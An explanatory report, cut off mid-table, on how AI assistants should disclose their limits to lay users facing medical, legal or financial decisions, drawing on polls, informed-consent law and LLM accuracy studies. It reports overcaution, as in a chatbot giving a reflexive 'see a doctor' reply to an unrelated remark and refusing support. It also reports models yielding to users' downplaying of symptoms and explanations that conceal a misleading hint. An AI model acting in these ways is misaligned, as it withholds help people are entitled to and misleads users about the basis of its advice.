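# How AI assistants should tell laypeople about their limits when the stakes are high

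## Why laypeople need to know an AI assistant's limits

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a system that a company has trained to produce text. Anyone can ask one a question in everyday words, and people now ask about high-stakes decisions, such as whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, whether to accept a landlord's offer, or where to put a pension. Many of these people are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the field they are asking about. Some act on the answer, and a bad outcome may be serious and hard to reverse.

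AI assistants make mistakes, and on some matters they cannot give dependable help. A growing body of research examines what they should tell lay users about these limits, and how. Most of this research concerns health. Law and money have received less attention, and the findings from health may not apply to them in the same way.

### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Of all adults, 19% had used one to understand or compare treatments for a physical complaint, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a second KFF (2026) poll, taken in May, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February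 and got a lower figure, with a quarter or fewer saying they use chatbots for medical advice. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap, since KFF asked about information as well as advice.

In Britain, the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 233 of those 1,428 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users were less likely to have asked a solicitor than other people with disputes (33.9% compared with 44.6%).

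Percentages for AI use in money matters depend heavily on the group being measured. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports for the polling firm Gallup that three-quarters of Americans sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those seekers used AI tools, or roughly 14% of all adults. Gallup surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 and over (The Commercial Record, 2026). Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) used a broader question and found a higher share, 25% of 1,000 adults. Fewer had acted on what they learned, with 9% having made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending and 5% having made a specific investment.

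### Why a lay user is badly placed to catch an error

An LLM produces wrong answers by the same process as right ones, so both are written in the same orderly prose. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that LLMs imitate the outward signs of expertise, such as citations and a confident tone. In people, those signs are some evidence of expertise. According to *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), citizens often take fluency as a sign of technical expertise because they have few other reliable signs to go by. An LLM, however, writes fluently whether or not the content is sound.

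Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that lay readers notice little of the difference between accurate and inaccurate AI answers. They took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer them. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed an answer as low in accuracy when most of the four rated it "maybe" or worse. Then 96 lay readers each judged ten answers without knowing their source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors' own.

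GPT-3 is long obsolete, so its 44% rate of poor answers can't be used to estimate how a 2026 assistant would perform. The findings about readers probably still apply, because a newer model doesn't give them more medical knowledge. Readers' responses to answers that physicians accepted and answers that they doubted differed by only eight percentage points. However, the readers were only imagining themselves as patients, and someone with a real symptom might read more or less carefully.

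*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a small study with later models, had similar results. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians found clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople found all three about equally trustworthy, easy to understand and actionable. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With only ten lay raters, these results are merely suggestive. People do catch some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how users judge medical advice from a chatbot, users were strongly sceptical of some inaccurate answers but showed notable agreement with others.

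Checking an AI assistant's answer takes the same knowledge that laypeople lacked when they asked the question. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites the last national assessment of health literacy, which placed only 12% of American adults at the "proficient" level and 36% at "basic" or below. Of the users who described their habits for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter adjusted their checking to the possible consequences of an error, and 11% said they did not check at all. Few explained why they didn't check, and the researchers attributed most cases to a lack of knowledge of the field. For law, *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) draws on 153 Reddit users' accounts of legal advice from AI. A minority describe verifying the advice, for instance by comparing several models, but most do not mention verification. Some of those users may have checked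 without saying so, but the posts give little sign that checking is a habit.

People are more confident in their ability to judge chatbot answers than the evidence warrants. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults, and 69% of monthly users, were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information. If users cannot reliably judge an individual answer, they have to decide before asking whether an assistant is suitable for that kind of question at all. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) makes this argument for health, and it is the main reason lay users need to hear about limits beforehand.

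### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. The cause was sodium bromide, which he had bought online and eaten in place of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of salt, and when he consulted ChatGPT, he read that bromide can replace chloride. He had studied nutrition in college, which helped him design the experiment, but he did not know enough to recognise the danger. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

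The clinicians who wrote the report had no access to the man's chat log and accept that nobody will know for certain what ChatGPT told him. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They think the swap the man read about was likely meant for some other purpose, such as cleaning.

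So the case helps show how a lay reader can be harmed by an answer that may have been correct as chemistry. This reader did not know that the answer did not apply to food. The case is poor evidence of how often assistants mislead people.

In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth found problems with what their answers left out. This is some progress, but omissions are harder for a lay reader to notice than errors because there is nothing on the screen to doubt.

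OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had stated a limit in its terms, which exclude diagnosis and treatment from the intended uses of its services. A spokesperson pointed to those terms when a reporter for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* asked about the case. Nothing in the case report suggests that the terms influenced the man's decision.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that an assistant is competent and honest, while reliance is acting on what it says. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the two because people also rely on assistants for reasons other than trust, such as saving time and effort. KFF's March poll is consistent with this. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 69% trusted such tools at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, so about three in ten had consulted a source they did not much trust. Among all who had used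 AI for health, 65% cited speed as a major reason, while only 18% cited AI being as reliable as a health care provider.

Reliance is appropriate when the user follows right advice and does not follow wrong advice. There are two ways to miss:

| | User follows the advice | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

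A change in trust alone tends to make people follow both right and wrong answers more often, or both less often. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and that users follow 95% of the right ones and 87% of the wrong ones (the shares that readers called valid in the GPT-3 experiment, used here as stand-ins for behaviour). They follow 855 right answers and 87 wrong ones. If a warning makes them 20 percentage points less likely to follow any answer, they follow 675 right answers and 67 wrong ones. They avoid 20 errors but miss out on 180 pieces of good advice. That could still be worthwhile if the errors were deadly and the good advice trivial. But a warning does better if it widens the gap between the two rates, which requires helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

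Underreliance on AI assistants seldom leads to case reports, unlike overreliance, because the harm looks like bad luck. For example, an assistant might correctly tell a woman who asks about sudden weakness down one side of her body to call an ambulance, but she might wait until morning because she has heard that chatbots make things up. Ibrahim and colleagues trace such disuse partly to machines' past errors, after which people may ignore accurate recommendations.

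Underreliance also does more harm when people have nobody else to ask. Among people who had used AI for health, 18% told KFF that a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, and 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider. In households with incomes below $40,000, the share citing cost was 32%. If a warning drives these people away from a sound answer, many will not get a better one from a doctor.

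### A man with a new prescription

A 68-year-old man who has just been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, might ask an AI assistant whether he should take the blood thinner his doctor prescribed. He feels well, and the drug makes a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely. His question would not be unusual. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found them using chatbots to negotiate decisions with their clinicians.

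A patient who asks an AI assistant about a drug cannot see how often it is wrong on questions like his, or whether this answer is unreliable. He does not know whether the answer rests on current guidelines or on older text from the training data. He also cannot tell what influenced it. Afolabi and colleagues added a false hint to 100 medical exam questions, naming a wrong option as correct, and the three models' accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Two of the three models almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Patients do not write such crude hints, but if this patient adds that his brother bled badly on the same drug, he cannot know how much that sentence affected the reply.

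The assistant may have only his message to go on. He may not mention his kidney function, the ibuprofen he takes for his knee, an old stomach ulcer or his blood pressure. He may not say why the doctor chose this drug, which of the two dangers he fears more, or whether he has already stopped taking the tablets. People leave out details they do not know are important. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The law students conveyed 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The sample is tiny and the field is law, but patients would probably do no better.

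AI assistants often don't ask for missing information. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on medical conversations in which the right advice changed as the patient disclosed more. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even under an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Missing information of this kind may help explain why, in an Oxford trial, lay users working with an assistant did much worse than the assistant did alone.

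The man can't meaningfully consent to relying on the answer unless he learns about these gaps. Assistants and their makers commonly mark limits in four ways. A hedge expresses uncertainty about one statement in an answer, such as a note that the usual dose may be wrong for him if his kidneys are weak. A disclaimer is a general warning that stays the same whatever the answer, like the line under a chat window saying that AI can make mistakes. A referral advises him to consult a specific kind of person or service, such as the pharmacist who filled his prescription. A refusal withholds the answer, with or without a referral.

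## What would make a user's consent meaningful

Informed consent comes from medicine and medical research, where patients must agree before surgery and volunteers must agree before an experiment. Philosophers and judges have spent half a century working out when such agreement is valid. They had doctors in mind, and some of what they say fits chatbots badly, but theirs is the most developed account of what a person needs to know before accepting a risk on someone else's word.

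### What informed consent requires

Writers usually divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. A professional explains the treatment, and the patient understands the explanation, is under no pressure, is able to decide, and agrees. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, report wide agreement on this list but criticise it as a definition. They think medical convention and malpractice law have made it focus too much on what doctors say. Disclosure isn't strictly necessary, for instance, because a physician who needs a procedure they already know well can give well-informed consent without any explanation.

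Their own definition requires that the patient have substantial understanding, be substantially free of control by others, act intentionally, and authorise a professional to do something. Authorising treatment means giving the doctor permission to proceed and taking on some of the responsibility for what follows. A patient who merely goes along with a proposal, or submits to the doctor's orders as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, has not authorised anything.

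Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorising something from giving "effective" consent, which only has to satisfy an institution's rules. In one of their examples, a 19-year-old thinks carefully and gives a kidney to her twin, in a state where people can't consent to surgery until 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is not legally effective. Conversely, a North Carolina statute made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient who signed did not. Accepting an assistant's terms of service is much like signing that form, since a click can satisfy the company's rules even if the user hasn't read the terms.

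They also confine informed consent to medicine and research. O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), treats it more broadly, as part of everyday transactions such as buying a train ticket. Even on the broader view, a chatbot user's position differs from a patient's. A surgeon needs permission because surgery involves cutting into the patient. An assistant that answers a man's question about a blood thinner does nothing to him, and he decides whether to take the tablet. He can consent instead to the risk that the answer is wrong. The conditions of understanding, intention and freedom from control apply to him directly. Authorisation applies only loosely, unless the assistant also acts for him, for example by cancelling his repeat prescription.

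### Which risks a person has to hear about

Nobody can explain everything, so the law needs a test for what doctors must disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what their profession customarily discloses. The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would find relevant, given their own values, which other people might not share.

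*Canterbury v Spence*, a 1972 decision of a federal appeals court in Washington, moved American law away from the professional standard. A surgeon had not told his 19-year-old patient that an operation on his spine carried a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients. They also objected that a professional standard would let doctors decide how much patients may know, although the decision about treatment belongs to the patient. They instead based disclosure on whether a risk is material, meaning that a sensible patient in the same situation would probably consider it when deciding.

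The judges rejected "full" disclosure as unrealistic and did not require doctors to guess each patient's private values. A risk's importance depends on its likelihood and its severity, so even a very small chance of death can be material. Doctors need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know, such as infection after surgery.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted part of the individual standard. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, and had a policy of not mentioning this risk because women who heard of it would ask for caesareans, which the obstetrician thought were against their interests. The baby suffered a serious injury. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material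 risks and any sensible alternatives. It counted a risk as material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably give it weight, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The test for the particular patient came from an Australian case about a patient who was blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

Two further points in the judgment are relevant to AI assistants. Whether a risk is material can't be reduced to a percentage, because it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and what the alternatives are. Disclosure also can't depend on patients asking about risks. The UK Supreme Court observed that people who know least about the risks are least able to ask about them, even though they need the information most.

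By analogy, an assistant's limitation is material if knowing about it could change what this user decides. For the man with atrial fibrillation, it is material that the assistant has not seen his kidney results, because weak kidneys could make the usual dose dangerous. The assistant's occasional misquotations of poetry would not affect his decision. Most adults may already know that AI can make mistakes, just as they have heard of the risk of infection. They are less likely to know that an assistant can answer without noticing that it lacks a fact the advice depends on.

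One weakness of the analogy is that an assistant may know only what the user has typed. The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* thought a doctor could judge what was material because the doctor knew the patient's background or could find it out. An assistant can judge from a single message what would matter to a reasonable person, but it usually has to ask questions to learn what matters to this user.

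### Why a longer warning can mean less consent

O'Neill argues that people consent to an act as it is described to them, and that their consent does not automatically extend to everything the description implies. After Alder Hey Hospital in Liverpool removed organs from children who had died, some parents objected that they had agreed only to the removal of tissue. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents' objection was logically sound, because people can accept a statement without seeing everything that follows from it. Similarly, a user who accepts that AI can make mistakes has not thereby accepted that the dose it suggests may be too high for him.

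O'Neill proposes giving people a limited amount of accurate, relevant information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw their consent. The information has to be limited because a description can always be extended, and long ones exhaust the reader. People who decide without asking for more have judged what they were given to be enough, and nobody has deceived them.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that consent depends on a successful exchange between people, so even a complete disclosure is not enough if the user does not take it in. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of doctors, who do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". Manson and O'Neill trace the preference for longer forms to a mistaken picture of communication, which they call the conduit/container model in their chapter *How to rethink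 informed consent*. In this model, information flows from a sender to a receiver like goods through a pipe. The model draws attention to the content and hides the act of communicating, so it implies that a company has informed its users once the text is on the page.

Unlike a consent form, a chatbot can answer questions, so it can state its most important limitation in one sentence and say more when the user asks. This is close to what O'Neill recommends, provided that the further answers are accurate.

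There is still a case for complete disclosure somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consent forms listing every serious risk can grow so long that people understand less. If only comprehension mattered, it would be right to omit some serious risks. Many people find that unacceptable, perhaps because disclosure also makes institutions accountable. A long public document about an assistant's failures can help journalists, regulators and researchers even if hardly any users read it, but users still need to be told briefly about the relevant limit before they act.

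### The argument applied to AI assistants

The case for telling users about an assistant's limits can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Relying on an assistant's advice in a high-stakes choice exposes the user to a risk of serious harm.
2. Exposing someone to such a risk is acceptable only if that person accepts it knowingly.
3. Accepting the risk knowingly requires understanding the assistant's material limitations.
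4. Therefore the assistant, or its maker, must convey those limitations to the user.

Critics of premise 1 can point out that nobody makes the user act on the advice. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, who cannot stop the surgeon, someone reading an answer can close the window or ring a pharmacist.

However, Mrs Montgomery's complaint was also about advice. She complained that her doctor had left her with an incomplete picture of her options, not that anyone had operated on her without permission. The UK Supreme Court described the doctor's duty as a duty to take care not to expose a person to a risk that she would otherwise have avoided. Incomplete advice from an assistant can expose people in the same way. The man who ate sodium bromide for three months was free to stop at any time, but the freedom to ignore advice protects users only if they can tell which advice to ignore. The lay readers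 in the GPT-3 experiment accepted most of the low-accuracy answers.

The objection still shows that the duty should vary in strength. The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* based the doctor's duty partly on the patient's almost complete dependence on the doctor for information. A user who also has a doctor, a leaflet and a search engine depends much less on a chatbot. Relying on an assistant may lower a person's risk if the alternative is to guess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of an intervention, the extent to which it involves contested values, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. A question about stopping a heart drug ranks much higher on several of these factors than one about removing a wine stain.

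KFF's polling found that some people ask AI about their health because they cannot afford to see a provider. If such a user has no decent alternative, her acceptance of the risk may not seem meaningful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers think his consent is involuntary, but the same reasoning would mean that a rich patient can't consent to an unpleasant drug when her only alternative is death, which seems plainly wrong. One answer is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options, as a robber's threat does. An assistant normally adds an option, so a user with nowhere else to go can still consent to rely on it.

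Information about limits is also more useful to her than this objection suggests. She may not be able to see a doctor about everything, but if she knows which part of an answer is dependable, she can act on that part and save her money for a clinic visit about the rest. Telling her about a free clinic would do more for her freedom than any warning, because it would give her a real alternative.

Premise 2 states a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, though companies might be tempted to treat it as sufficient. O'Neill calls informed consent "one tip of the ethical iceberg" and notes that an unnecessarily risky treatment may be wrong even if the patient agrees to it. If a company knew that its assistant often missed the signs of a stroke and could fix the fault, warning users would not excuse leaving it in place. How safe an assistant must be before release is also a single decision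 for all its users, like a standard for drinking water, which O'Neill points out no authority can adjust to each person's consent. A user's consent can only govern whether that user relies on a particular answer.

Nobody can list every way a general-purpose assistant can fail, because it answers questions about almost anything and can fail in ways its maker has never seen. A medicine's known side effects, by contrast, fit in a leaflet. If premise 3 required users to understand every possible failure, nobody could knowingly rely on an assistant.

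In medicine, the courts require doctors to disclose only material risks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ethicists generally allow consent when side effects are unknown only because the science is at an early stage. Users can likewise learn which kinds of failure are relevant to their decision and that others may exist. The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by the philosophers Keren and Lev that consent can remain valid if patients know that their understanding is poor and withhold judgement accordingly. This proposal suits assistants well, because users who know how little they can check have a reason to be cautious.

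Bromwich and Millum (2013) raise a harder problem for premise 3 by arguing that consent can be valid even when the person does not understand everything that the other party ought to have disclosed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires at least that the person understand what she is authorising. A chatbot user would similarly need to understand that the answer comes from a system that has not examined her, may lack facts she left out, and can be wrong without any visible sign. For the other material limitations, it may be enough that she had a fair chance to understand them. This weaker version of premise 3 is easier to defend, and it still rules out hiding a material limitation in terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

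**Some users do not want to know.** The UK Supreme Court accepted that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear she would rather not hear them, just as people may ignore the leaflet in a box of tablets. Informed consent is a right, and people can often waive a right. But a user who has said nothing has not waived anything, and a user can't decline information without knowing roughly what it concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes waivers that people can take back as the easiest to accept. One example is a request to skip the details until the user asks for them, which an assistant could easily honour.

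Under this conclusion, both the assistant and its maker have to tell users about the assistant's limitations, but they have different information. The maker can run thousands of test cases and learn how often the assistant misses an emergency. But it can't know in advance that this man takes ibuprofen for his knee, which makes an error about bleeding more dangerous for him. The assistant can learn that only from the conversation. So the maker has to find the limitations and train the assistant to raise them, and the assistant has to tell the user about the ones that matter in his case. Neither has to repeat what the user already knows, such as the basics of dosing when the user is a pharmacist.

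### Consent to the product and consent to an answer

A user consents to an assistant as a product once, usually by accepting its terms when opening an account. Consent to rely on an answer is separate and, if given at all, is given each time the user decides whether to follow advice. Product consent can cover things that stay the same across conversations, such as what the company does with the user's data or that no clinician reads the replies, but it cannot cover a limitation that arises only from a later question. For example, someone who signed up in March for help with a cover letter did not then accept the risk of a wrong answer about warfarin in October.

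Bioethicists similarly tend to frown on patients giving general consent to whatever the doctor thinks best, and usually prefer consent to specific decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Asking for consent before every answer would be absurd, though. In the encyclopedia's example, a busy nurse does not owe each patient a long explanation of the minor risks of a blood test. For most questions, product consent and common sense are enough. Separate consent matters when the choice is serious, and it has to come before any step the user can't undo. O'Neill notes that patients can withdraw from further chemotherapy but can't have an appendix put back. Likewise, a user can stop relying on an assistant's pension advice, but may not be able to reverse a transfer of the money.

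Three kinds of user show where each form of consent breaks down.

A panicked father types that his toddler has swallowed a button battery. The terms he accepted months ago don't help him now, and he is in a poor state to weigh an explanation of how LLMs fail. Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as the ability to perform a particular task, which varies by degree and over time, so a person who can normally make a decision may be unable to make it while terrified. Both courts excuse doctors from seeking consent in an emergency when the patient cannot decide. The father is conscious and can decide something, so the exception does not fit exactly, but the reason for it still applies because delay is the greatest danger. The assistant should tell him at once to get emergency help. It should add that it cannot assess the child, which takes only a few words and supports the instruction, and leave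 its other limitations for later.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant whether she can stop taking her antidepressant. An age rule in the product's terms may decide whether her consent to using it is effective, but the rule is a poor guide to what she can understand. Like the 19-year-old kidney donor, she may grasp her situation well and still fall below a legal line. She may also be more impulsive than she sounds, and the assistant may not know her age. Faden and Beauchamp hold that when people are not autonomous enough to consent, someone should arrange another way of authorising the decision, out of concern for their welfare. In her case, this suggests involving a parent, the prescriber or a school nurse. It is no reason to tell her less about the assistant's limits. She needs to hear, in simple words, that stopping suddenly can make her ill and that the assistant can't see how she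 is doing. If she can't give full consent, the assistant should also be more cautious about what it advises.

Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation writes "just tell me what to do" after two long replies. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient can autonomously hand all treatment decisions to a physician. A physician who accepts takes on responsibility for them. An assistant can't take responsibility for anything, and its maker may have disclaimed it, as OpenAI's terms do by excluding diagnosis and treatment. In that case, nobody would have accepted responsibility for the decision the man handed over.

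His request still deserves respect, and he probably wanted a shorter answer rather than to be kept unaware of the risks. The assistant could tell him to keep taking the tablets as prescribed until he has spoken to his doctor or pharmacist, and to get urgent help if he has black stools or has hit his head. It could add that the ibuprofen he mentioned raises his risk of bleeding, so he should ask about it today. This gives him a direct instruction and includes the facts that could change what he does. He can waive the explanation of how those facts apply to him, but leaving out the facts would be risky even if he asked for it, because he does not know what they are.

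### What users and clinicians ask for

Few researchers have asked chatbot users what informed consent should involve. Tang, Qian and colleagues did so in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations. They surveyed 32 people who used LLMs for support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

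Users came to the chatbots with expectations that nobody had corrected. One thought of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles, and was angry when it would not discuss something. Another assumed that if Google knows a lot, AI should know everything about mental health. A third saw the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online conflict. Chatbots had refused 13 of the 32 surveyed users when they sought support.

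Both users and professionals wanted the chatbot's limits explained before people became deeply involved with it. One user suggested making everyone go through a brief explanation of how the chatbot works and what it can and cannot do. Another saw this as a form of care. The professionals wanted more than a generic disclaimer and drew on their own practice. One tells every patient at the start that she must act if she believes they may kill themselves, so that they know this before deciding what to tell her. Another proposed something like a medicine label, listing the signs that the tool has stopped helping and may be doing harm.

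These two suggestions extend the idea of a material limitation. The therapist tells the patient what will happen if the patient says certain things. A chatbot could similarly tell users in advance that it will stop or redirect some conversations, since someone who knew this might take a crisis elsewhere. The medicine label covers changes over months of use, which neither consent at sign-up nor a note on a single answer would address. A user might need to hear about such changes again after weeks of nightly conversations.

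The interviews also support Manson and O'Neill's view that stating a limit is not the same as communicating it. One man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He had not asked for medical advice, and he felt the chatbot was no longer on his side. Another user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell something she said had triggered them.

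The study shows what some people want, but not whether it would work. The participants volunteered, and the researchers showed them six design ideas drawn from the survey, which may have prompted some of their requests. Nobody tested whether a compulsory explanation would change what users expect or how far they rely on the chatbot. Users who say in an interview that they want a brief introduction might click past it without reading when they use the chatbot late at night.

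Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, make a more formal proposal for patients in sub-Saharan Africa. It covers AI systems that diagnose patients or decide how urgent a case is without required human review. Their examples include software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where a missed case can leave a patient untreated and infectious, and chatbots in Ghana that assess symptoms by phone. Under what they call "agent-aware informed consent", patients would learn, in plain words and their own language, that a computer system, not a clinician, analysed their data, that it works from patterns learned from data, and that they have the right to ask for human review. A spoken sentence from a health worker would serve better than a long form. Brown and Yamoah present their principles as hypotheses for others to test.

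The proposal suits a patient who doesn't know that AI is involved, but someone who opens ChatGPT already knows, so the first statement adds little. The list also leaves out the system's error rate, although Brown and Yamoah criticise the Tanzanian programme for not telling patients about it. By the courts' test, the error rate may well be material, since a patient with a persistent cough and a negative result might seek a second test after learning how often the software misses the disease.

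The right to human review would help users of general-purpose assistants most, but it is also the hardest part to provide. A clinic with a radiologist can have them review an X-ray, but a person using a consumer chatbot at home usually has to find a reviewer themselves, and may not find one if they have no doctor to ask.

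## What kinds of limits an assistant has, and which ones matter to a decision

An assistant can tell users about the limits that matter to their decision only if it has some idea of what can go wrong with its answer. Sorting LLM failures by what the user would need to hear is more useful here than sorting them by cause, as researchers often do, because a lay user can do little with the fact that the training data was thin. This gives seven kinds: false statements, omissions, missing facts about the user, outdated knowledge, agreement with the user's own theory, different answers to similar questions, and failures that arise between user and assistant. The kinds overlap, and one bad answer can involve several.

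### Seven kinds of limit

Some answers contain false statements. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM that advised a user in Britain to call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. An assistant could catch this error while answering, because the two numbers belong to different countries. An invented dose doesn't contradict anything else in the reply, so catching it depends on how well the LLM's confidence matches its accuracy.

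An answer can also be true but leave out what matters most. In two conversations from the same trial, the LLM expanded on a term in the user's message that was not central to the problem ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other) instead of giving a broad response. An assistant can check a draft against a list of what such an answer should cover, but this won't catch a point that the list also omits.

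Missing facts about the user are easier to notice. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, did not tell the LLM where the pain was or how bad or frequent it was, all of which can point to gallstones. Any question about pain is incomplete without a location, so an assistant can see the gap and ask. It is harder for the assistant to think to ask about facts that apply to only a few people, such as an old stomach ulcer.

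An LLM's knowledge goes out of date as the world changes after its training ends. Suppose a government raises the age at which people can draw a private pension, and a saver asks when she can retire. An assistant trained before the change might give her the previous age with no sign that anything was wrong, because it has no record of the change. But it can recognise that pension ages, tax thresholds and treatment guidelines change, and look up the current rule if it has web access.

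An assistant may also lean towards what the user already believes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In some messages, the user played down the symptoms or mentioned family or friends who did. These messages were more likely to get less urgent advice, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. In borderline cases, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with such remarks. Few of these shifts can have been dangerous, since only 3 of the 480 borderline answers recommended less urgency than physicians had accepted. In clear-cut urgent cases, the remarks had no detectable effect.

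An assistant could notice a remark of this kind and ignore it when working out its advice. But in the false-hint experiment, two of the three models rarely mentioned the hint that had misled them, so an assistant's explanation is a poor guide to whether it ignored the remark.

An assistant can give different advice in response to identical messages. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases from an online community where people had asked whether and where to seek care. Each model received each case ten times. One model, o4-mini-high, was right on some runs and wrong on others for 20 of the 45 cases. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, was more consistent.

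Small changes to a message can also change an assistant's response. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' scenarios, a person had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis notice in all 16 tests that described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 that added laboratory values and vital signs. An assistant producing a single reply has no other reply to compare it with, so it can't detect this kind of failure. Its maker can find the failure by repeating questions, and a user may find it by asking again in a new conversation.

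Finally, a sound answer can fail to reach the user. Hua and colleagues give the example of a reply to someone who is dizzy. The person's next step should have been to give more information, but the reply asked for it only at the end, after other medical content, and a dizzy reader might never get that far. An assistant can control the order of its reply, but it can't see what the user understood or did next unless it asks. Researchers can find out by watching people use the assistant.

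### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues ran such a test between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until all three agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

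The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that informed the choice.

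When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing an action, and the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

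The conversations show where the knowledge went missing.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
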